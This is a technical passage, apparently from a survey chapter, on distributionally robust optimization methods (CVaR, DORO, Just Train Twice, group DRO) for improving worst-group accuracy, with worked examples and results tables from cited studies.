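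Hashimoto and colleagues next tested the idea on people, though they simulated the passage of time. They built text autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. For each share they trained one simple language model with ERM and one with DRO. They asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the ten systems. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing.

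The researchers used these answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on a dialect's share of the training data, then used the estimates to simulate repeated retraining. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight falls for Standard American English.

Nobody in this study stopped using a product, and the researchers assigned each worker a dialect they might not speak. The results therefore measure how useful people found each system for typing a given kind of text, which is only a stand-in for how speakers of the dialect would behave. Under DRO, satisfaction was higher for African-American English than for Standard American English. Judging by the workers' comments, they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what they cared about. Hashimoto and colleagues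 advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss people it favours may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

### When the loss only counts mistakes

For classifiers, there is a more basic difficulty. Suppose that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and that the error rate is $e$. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases contains as many errors as will fit, so

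$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min(1,\ e/\alpha).$$

This depends only on the overall error rate. For example, suppose one classifier misclassifies 10 of the 20 Bs and none of the 80 As, while another misclassifies 3 of the Bs and 12 of the As. The highest group error rate is 50% for the first and 15% for the second. But CVaR at 0.2 is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so DRO selects the first, as ERM does. If $\alpha$ is below both overall error rates, CVaR is 1 for both classifiers and cannot rank them.

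In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that the worst-case error rate over any f-divergence ball rises with the average error rate $e$ until it reaches 1. Every error has the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some errors more than others. For a chi-square ball of radius $r$, the worst case is $e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$, capped at 1.

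In practice, developers train on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which also depends on the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues extend their result to common substitutes, assuming that the divergence is differentiable, the developer knows the exact data distribution, and the model can be any function of the input. Under these assumptions, at least one DRO solution predicts the most probable label for every input, as ERM does.

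To see why, suppose that groups A and B make up 80% and 20% of the data and have identical inputs, but the right label is "yes" for A and "no" for B. ERM with the logistic loss gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. With a chi-square ball of radius 1/4, the adversary can raise group B's share to 0.4, and the probability that minimises the worst-case loss falls to 0.6. The prediction is still "yes", which is wrong for every member of B. A larger radius can lower the probability to one half but no further, because below one half group A would have the higher loss and the adversary would give it the extra weight instead.

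If the inputs reveal each person's group, predicting the most probable label also gives every group its lowest possible error, so the theorem's result is harmless in that case. Real models have limited flexibility and must compromise between groups. For such models, including neural networks with a single output, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result, that any stationary point of the DRO problem (where small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises bad predictions more heavily. They conclude that DRO still aims at the lowest error on the training distribution and becomes more sensitive to outliers. But a steeper loss can lead a limited model to make different mistakes. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with typewritten digits, a linear classifier trained by DRO made fewer errors on the hidden minority.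 The objection is therefore stronger against choosing models by their robust error rate than against training them on a smooth robust loss.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the uncertainty set. The developer sorts the training data into categories, and the adversary may change the categories' proportions but not the distribution within any of them. Errors concentrated in one category then cost more than errors spread over all of them. In four tests, they merged the classes of a dataset into broader ones and used the original classes as categories. They trained linear models with a KL radius of 0.5, and obtained these percentages of wrong predictions, where the last three columns give the error under the worst mix of categories within the same radius:

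| Task | ERM, average | DRO, average | Restricted DRO, average | ERM, worst mix | DRO, worst mix | Restricted DRO, worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 19.0 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| Satellite images | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letters | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| Digits | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Unrestricted DRO did worse than ERM on both measures in all four tasks. The restricted version had the lowest error under the worst mix, though on letters its average error was nearly twice that of ERM. It also requires a category for every training example, so it cannot protect unlabelled groups.

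### Outliers that look like a minority

A mislabelled or corrupted example can have a high loss under any sensible model, and without group labels the adversary gives it extra weight, just as it does a person the model serves badly. In the running example, suppose five of the 80 people in group A have a loss of 3 under model 1, perhaps because their labels are wrong. The worst 20 people are now those five and 15 people from group B, so CVaR at 0.2 rises to $(5\times3+15\times1.0)/20=1.5$, although group B's loss is still 1.0.

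This can lead DRO to choose a worse model. Suppose the only alternative to model 1 has a loss of 0.4 on every A, including the five, and 1.2 on every B. It is worse than model 1 for 95 of the 100 people. ERM keeps model 1 because its average loss is 0.425, compared with 0.56 for the alternative. DRO chooses the alternative because its CVaR, 1.2, is lower than model 1's.

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and still resist outliers. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, propose to ignore a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples with the highest losses. At each training step, their algorithm takes these steps:

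1. Compute the loss of every example in a small random batch, and sort the losses.
2. Drop the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that gives the CVaR or chi-square worst case for the remaining examples.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that worst case.

With $\epsilon=0.05$, the algorithm drops the five outliers under model 1, and the CVaR of the other 95 people is 1.0. Under the alternative it drops five Bs, and the CVaR is 1.03, so model 1 again does better. The margin is narrow because the five discarded Bs are real people with high losses. The algorithm could drop an entire group from training if the group's share is below $\epsilon$.

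Zhai and colleagues prove that trimming limits the damage from an arbitrary fraction $\epsilon$ of outliers. If the $2k$-th moment of the loss is at most $\sigma^{2k}$ on clean data, the chosen model's CVaR exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times $\sigma\epsilon^{1-1/(2k)}$. For a chi-square ball, the exponent of $\epsilon$ is only $1/2-1/(2k)$. With $k=2$ and 1% outliers, these powers of $\epsilon$ are about 0.03 and 0.32, so chi-square DRO is much more exposed to outliers. No method can improve on these rates, but the guarantees assume that training finds the best model, which is not certain for neural networks.

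Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, to show that outliers harm DRO in practice. DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. They removed the 200 examples that ERM fitted worst, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. DRO then trained steadily and performed well on unaltered test data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO's accuracy fell sharply and ERM's only slightly.

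They compared the methods on COMPAS and two larger datasets: CelebA, in which the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and CivilComments, in which it is to detect toxic online comments. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR, trimmed | Chi-square | Chi-square, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
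| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in every case, but the gain for chi-square DRO on CelebA was less than one point, well within the uncertainty. With CVaR on CelebA, it also raised average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%, close to ERM's 95.0%.

The guarantee for a group of known size gives limited guidance on which setting will work best for a neural network. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up 0.85% of the training data, but the best $\alpha$ for untrimmed CVaR was 0.1 (10%) and the best $\epsilon$ for chi-square DRO was 1%, both larger than the group's share.

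### Inferring which examples a model neglects

Another way to deal with outliers is to give the adversary less freedom. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, make the weights a simple function of an example's input and label. The adversary can then emphasise a region where errors cluster, but it cannot easily single out errors scattered at random. If $f_i$ is the adversary's score for example $i$, between 0 and 1, the weight is

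$$1+\frac{n f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

These weights average 2 and never fall below 1, so every example keeps at least half of its ordinary influence.

They tested the method on income (Adult), law school (LSAC) and COMPAS data, using AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. These are the AUCs for the group with the lowest value; for DRO they come from the version tuned for the best overall AUC:

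| Dataset | ERM | Chi-square DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains over ERM were small, and on COMPAS the method did worse than ERM. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that this was because COMPAS has noisy labels and inputs that are weak predictors of group membership. A linear model could predict race with only 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These figures are imperfect evidence because they depend on how common the largest racial group is. On Adult and LSAC, the method also beat ordinary training with examples weighted in inverse proportion to the size of their known group.

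In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use no adversary. They train a model by ERM for a limited time, then train a second model, giving much more weight to the training examples the first got wrong. The method relies on the first model learning an easy shortcut. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, so a briefly trained model tends to misclassify the few that appear on land. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the errors.

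Liu and colleagues compared the method with CVaR and with group DRO, which uses a group label for every training example. The fourth dataset, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
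| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It beat CVaR partly because it fixes the set of emphasised examples after the first stage, while CVaR selects a new set as the losses change. On Waterbirds, CVaR's set at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, compared with nearly 90% for Just Train Twice. When Liu and colleagues updated the Just Train Twice set every 10 epochs (passes through the data), worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

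The specific examples that the first model misclassifies seem to matter less than the groups they come from. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified bird image with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method therefore works much like reweighting by group, with the first model's mistakes as a rough substitute for group labels.

### Group labels for validation

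The results for Just Train Twice and DORO depend on group labels, because the researchers chose settings and final models by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The worst-group accuracy of CVaR fell to 62.0% and 36.1% respectively.

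Zhai and colleagues found the same problem on CelebA. The worst-group accuracy of trimmed CVaR was 72.2% when they selected models with group labels, 45.4% when they selected for average accuracy and 39.8% when they selected for the lowest CVaR. ERM selected for average accuracy reached 45.8%, so trimmed CVaR lost its advantage without group labels. Part of the difficulty is that a robust error rate ranks classifiers by their average error, as Hu and colleagues proved. Zhai and colleagues infer that no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy for all possible groups unless the developer knows or assumes something about the groups.

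A few labelled validation examples may be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 of them and 82.2% on CelebA with 993. With half as many on Waterbirds, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

Recent work often still requires group labels in the validation data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without labels. *ProME* (2026) learns its internal features without group labels, but uses labelled validation data to refit the final classifier and choose between models. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) presents a method that needs no group labels in training or validation and achieves consistently higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice.

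Plain CVaR has also worked without any group labels. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, trained a system to predict the next item a shopper would view. They grouped users by taste for popular or niche items and by length of viewing history, and selected models by overall ranking quality, scored from 0 to 1. For users with niche tastes, the score was 0.212 with ERM and 0.228 with CVaR. Group DRO scored 0.216 with the taste groups and 0.224 with the history groups, and could not use both at once. CVaR also had the highest overall score, 0.241 compared with 0.223 for ERM. Selecting by the overall score may have worked because the groups' scores rose with the average, whereas on CelebA the models with the highest average accuracy performed poorly on the worst group.

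| Method | Basis for choosing settings or models | Group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square DRO (Hashimoto and colleagues) | Assumed share of the smallest group | No |
| Adversarial reweighting (Lahoti and colleagues) | Overall AUC | No |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | Worst-group accuracy | Yes |
| DORO (Zhai and colleagues) | Worst-group accuracy | Yes |
| CVaR for recommendations (Acharya and colleagues) | Overall ranking quality | No |
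| *ProME* | Worst-group accuracy | Yes |

Labelling a small validation set costs much less than labelling all the training data, but someone must first decide which groups to label. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists this among the limits of methods that use group labels, since they assume the developer already knows which groups matter. A developer with no group labels can still train with CVaR or adversarial reweighting, but Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that it is then hard to tell whether the worst-off group has benefited.

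## Minimising the worst loss over labelled groups

A developer who has a group label for every training example can minimise the highest group loss directly, without using the worst examples as a stand-in. This method, group DRO, resembles the restricted method of Hu and colleagues but doesn't limit how far the groups' proportions can shift. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues adapted group DRO to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They found that it often makes no difference unless the developer also stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

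### The worst mixture is a single group

Suppose that there are $m$ groups and that $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, with weights $q_g$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. For any such mixture,

$$\sum_{g=1}^m q_gL_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The adversary reaches this limit by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so group DRO solves

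$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

If several groups tie for the highest loss, every mixture of them has that same loss. Group sizes do not appear in the formula, so a group with 1% of the data matters as much as one with 70%. The model does not take the group label as an input, so developers can use the model on people whose group they do not know.

Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups around spurious correlations, which help to predict the label in the training data but are not a real reason for it. Each combination of a label and a misleading attribute forms one group. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of each kind appear in their usual surroundings. In MultiNLI, the second of two sentences may follow from the first (entailment), contradict it or do neither (neutral), and contradictions often contain a negation such as "never" or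 "nobody". The groups have these numbers of training examples:

| Dataset | Larger groups | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land 3,498; waterbirds on water 1,057 | Landbirds on water 184; waterbirds on land 56 |
| CelebA | Women not blond 71,629; men not blond 66,874; blond women 22,880 | Blond men 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | No negation: entailment 67,376; neutral 66,630; contradiction 57,498 | Negation: contradiction 11,158; neutral 1,992; entailment 1,521 |

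### The training algorithm

The group with the highest loss can change from one training step to the next. An earlier algorithm moved its attention to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight, starts with equal weights and changes them gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Choose a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
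2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight by $e^{s\ell}$, where $s$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the example's loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

The second and third parts are called an exponentiated-gradient update. If we use all the data at once instead of single examples, the update is

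$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{sL_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{sL_h}}.$$

In the running example, model 1 has a loss of 0.1 on group A and 1.0 on group B. With equal starting weights and $s=1$, group B's new weight is

$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{0.1}+e^{1.0}}=\frac{2.718}{1.105+2.718}=0.71.$$

ERM gives group B a weight of only 0.2. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise group B's weight to 0.86. With a step size of 0.01, it would take 100 updates to reach 0.71. In practice the model changes too. As it improves on group B at the expense of group A, the gap between the losses shrinks and the weights change more slowly. If group A's loss becomes the higher one, its weight rises again.

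The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is convex.

### Results with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned two standard pretrained networks, ResNet50 for the images and BERT for the sentences. They first trained with the usual settings until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. They then tried two forms of stronger regularisation, meaning restrictions that prevent a perfect fit. One was a much larger penalty on the squared size of the parameters (an L2 penalty), and the other was early stopping, after one epoch for images and three for sentences. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

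| Training | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
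| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. With early stopping it helped on all three datasets, and its average test accuracy was at most three points below ERM's. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

The 79-point gap on Waterbirds with early stopping overstates group DRO's benefit, because a model trained with ERM for one epoch relies almost entirely on the background. Comparing each method at its best settings is fairer. After a wider search, group DRO led in worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

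### Why a perfect fit removes the difference

Losses such as the logistic loss are never negative. If a group makes up a share $p_g$ of the training data and the average loss is at most $\epsilon$, then $p_gL_g\le\epsilon$, so

$$L_g\le\frac{\epsilon}{p_g}.$$

The loss on the 56 waterbirds on land is therefore at most 86 times the average, so if the average is 0.0001, the loss on this group is below 0.009. As the average approaches zero, so does the loss on every group, and a model that fits the data perfectly minimises both objectives.

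Both objectives are then equally low for every model that fits the training data perfectly. A network can classify most birds by their backgrounds and memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss will be close to zero for every group, but it will misclassify many new waterbirds on land. With the usual settings, the low worst-group accuracy therefore comes from the gap between training and test performance, which group DRO does not measure.

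Under strong regularisation, the network can no longer fit all the groups at once, so there is again a trade-off between them. ERM then fits the larger groups at the expense of the smallest. With a strong L2 penalty on CelebA, worst-group training accuracy was 40.4% under ERM and 93.4% under group DRO. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so more of the training gain carries over to new data.

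Even so, the gap stays wider for small groups. On Waterbirds with a strong L2 penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an adjustment for group size:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and the developer chooses $C$. With $C=2$, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then treats the smaller group as the worse off until its training loss is at least 0.23 lower. In ERM the same terms would add up to a constant and have no effect.

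The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 96.6% to 93.7%, and at $C=4$ it favoured the small groups too much.

### Would fixed weights do as well?

Group DRO changes the group weights throughout training. A simpler method fixes the weights in advance and minimises the weighted average of the group losses. If the losses are convex, both methods lead to the same model when the fixed weights are the adversary's weights at the equilibrium of the min-max game.

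Those weights need not be equal or determined by the groups' sizes. Suppose a model predicts a single number $w$, with loss $w^2$ for group A and $4(1-w)^2$ for group B, and A makes up 80% of the data.

| Weight on B | Best $w$ | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (ERM) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 (equal weights) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The lowest possible worst-group loss is 0.44, which requires a weight of one third on B. Equal weights overcorrect and give A the higher loss. To find the right weights, a developer first has to solve the DRO problem or an equivalent one. Even the right weights may not be enough, because the weighted problem can have several solutions. If the two losses are $w$ and $1-w$, equal weights give an average of 0.5 for every $w$, but only $w=0.5$ minimises the worst loss.

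If the losses are not convex, there may be no group weights for which minimising the weighted average loss selects the same model as group DRO. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1.0), (1.0, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO selects the third. For any fixed weights, one of the first two has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so no weighting selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample with a continuous range of models, in which the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

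*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) shows that the equivalence holds only in part. For a finite list of groups with differentiable losses, every local minimum of the DRO problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses. Otherwise, some small change to the model would lower every group's loss, and therefore the highest one. But a stationary point need not be a minimum. Apart from a tiny extra term, the paper's example uses the losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. The larger of the two is lowest at $w=0$, where their equally weighted average has a local maximum, so gradient descent on the average would move away from the robust solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are uncommon in large networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be flat in most directions and curve upwards in the rest, though they admit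 that this needs more evidence.

They also prove a converse. Take any model that is a local minimum of a weighted average, and let $r_g$ be its loss on group $g$. The model is then a local minimum of the worst-case problem

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \{L_g(\theta)-r_g\}.$$

Almost any compromise between groups can therefore count as group DRO if one first subtracts the right amount from each group's loss. Subtracting nothing is also a choice, since it treats the same loss as equally bad in every group. In an illustration with a linear classifier, ERM was 97% accurate on the majority and 58% on the minority, while DRO was 83% and 82% accurate. Whether the minority's gain is worth the majority's drop in accuracy depends on the groups and cannot be settled mathematically.

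Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with the most common fixed weights, which give every group the same total weight. They implemented these by drawing examples from each group equally often and tuned each method separately. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
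| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, equal weights produced most of the gain, and sampling error could account for much of the rest. On MultiNLI, equal weights did worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to too much emphasis on the rare group, as in the example with $w$.

A developer may not need to find the exact weights. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide training data among four groups, assuming normally distributed features and the linear classifier that is most accurate on the training population. When the real and the misleading feature were equally informative, equal shares gave an average accuracy over the groups of 0.921. A tenth of the allocations they tried reached at least 0.918, including some that were far from equal. Average accuracy can be high even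 when one group's accuracy is low, but Pan and colleagues report similar results for worst-group accuracy in experiments on real datasets.

### When no weighting matters

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) raise a stronger objection to both fixed and changing weights for networks that can fit all their training data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* considers every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change during training. These methods include group DRO, CVaR and chi-square DRO.

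The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. The gradient for an example is a multiple of its input, so every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Suppose two examples have inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and targets 1 and 0, and the parameters start at zero. The parameters $(1,0,0)$ fit both examples but are not a combination of the two inputs. The only combination that fits both is $(2/3,-1/3,1/3)$. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore leads to these same parameters, and the weights affect only the path and speed of training.

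Zhai and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training inputs are linearly independent. In their experiment with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. With the logistic loss, a linear model's parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights, as long as no weight falls to zero.

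The result extends to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, whose predictions under ERM and under reweighting become identical as the width grows. If weak regularisation leaves the training loss below $\epsilon$, the network's predictions still differ from those of unregularised ERM only by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. Reweighting makes a difference only when regularisation is strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably, as in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

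This theory matches the CelebA results with the usual settings, where ERM and group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, but not the Waterbirds results, where group DRO was 17 points better even though both methods fitted the training data perfectly. The proofs assume a linear or extremely wide model and unlimited training time, and neither condition holds exactly for practical networks. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help in some easy tasks, but point to benchmarks from real applications on which these methods still did not significantly improve on ERM.

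### Simpler methods that use group labels

Deleting examples avoids the problem, because it changes which examples the model has to fit. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested this by randomly cutting every group to the size of the smallest. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and about 3% to 4% of CelebA and MultiNLI. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times and selected models by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. The test results, in per cent, were:

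| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Deleting examples | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the highest average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, deleting examples averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. The differences between the methods that use group labels were not statistically significant on any of these three datasets. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the earlier experiments, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely for good settings. Group DRO beat this well-tuned ERM on Waterbirds by 1.6 points, which is less than group DRO's variation between runs.

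Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because only 7% of its examples contain a negation, so the shortcut helps with a small part of the task and the model still needs plenty of data to learn the rest. Deleting 96% of the examples to remove a mild correlation does more harm than good. Group DRO can emphasise the rare groups without discarding any examples.

When the comparison was repeated without early stopping and with only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 points for equal weights, but only 1.5 points for deletion. This supports the theory that reweighting depends on regularisation. Deletion was also the fastest method, at 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that deleting data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error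 of linear maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails.

Last-layer retraining, another alternative to group DRO, needs group labels for only part of the data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) starts from the idea that an ERM network learns the real features, such as the shape of a bird, but its final layer gives too much weight to the background. The developer trains the whole network by ERM, sets aside a small dataset with equal numbers from each group, and retrains only the final layer on it. In the original experiments, this was about as accurate as group DRO. The method fails if the network has not learned the real features well. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical and other data and found that it can improve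 worst-group accuracy, but the retrained model may still rely on spurious correlations.

More recent comparisons are mixed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and last-layer retraining on much smaller datasets, most of them with 800 training images and only 8 in each minority group. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than both. The most consistent of these alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The teacher provides information that group DRO does not have. Delzer and Bender also used group DRO to repair a classifier that was already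 biased, whereas Sagawa and colleagues trained with it from the start.

The small groups also made settings harder to choose. A minority group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided this on Waterbirds by making the validation set more balanced than the training set, and warned that tuning would otherwise be harder and noisier.

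Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) had better results with group DRO on chest scans in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*. They scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In a task with four diagnoses, where each combination of sex and diagnosis was a group, plain group DRO scored 0.804, while focal loss, a common method that emphasises examples the model finds difficult, scored 0.777. When the groups were four hospitals and the task was to detect COVID-19, group DRO scored 0.817 and focal loss 0.827. In the study of shopping recommendations by Acharya and colleagues, CVaR without any labels did better than group DRO. Group DRO is no longer clearly the best method even where every example has a label. Deleting examples is an easy alternative to try first, unless the task resembles MultiNLI.

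### Mislabelled groups

Group labels may be wrong because records are outdated, people prefer not to disclose their group, or another classifier predicted the labels incorrectly. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) bound how much such errors can violate fairness constraints, and the same reasoning applies to any loss between 0 and 1. If the recorded group is as large as the true one and a fraction $\gamma$ of the true group's members have the wrong label, the two groups' average losses differ by at most $\gamma$. For example, if a model trained with group DRO has an error rate of 20% on the recorded group and 10% of the true group's members have the wrong label, its error rate on the true group is at most 30%.

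In the running example, suppose that 2 of the 20 Bs are labelled A and 2 As are labelled B. Model 1's loss on the recorded group B is $(18\times1.0+2\times0.1)/20=0.91$, compared with 1.0 for the true group. Group DRO still chooses model 2, and does so until 14 Bs have swapped labels with 14 As. At 16 swaps, Bs make up a fifth of both recorded groups, so the labels carry no information. Each recorded group's average loss then equals the overall average, and group DRO makes the same choice as ERM.

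Wang and colleagues propose two ways to protect the true groups. One guards against every distribution within a distance $\gamma$ of the recorded group's distribution, which can be very cautious. The other uses a small extra dataset with both true and recorded group labels to estimate how often each kind of labelling error occurs.

A related attribute can sometimes replace the one that defines the groups. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with a label for wearing lipstick in place of the label for being male. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM. Automatic labels are less dependable when the minority is tiny. Delzer and Bender tried an existing tool that clusters images by the parts a model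 relies on, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

### Weights that collapse onto one group

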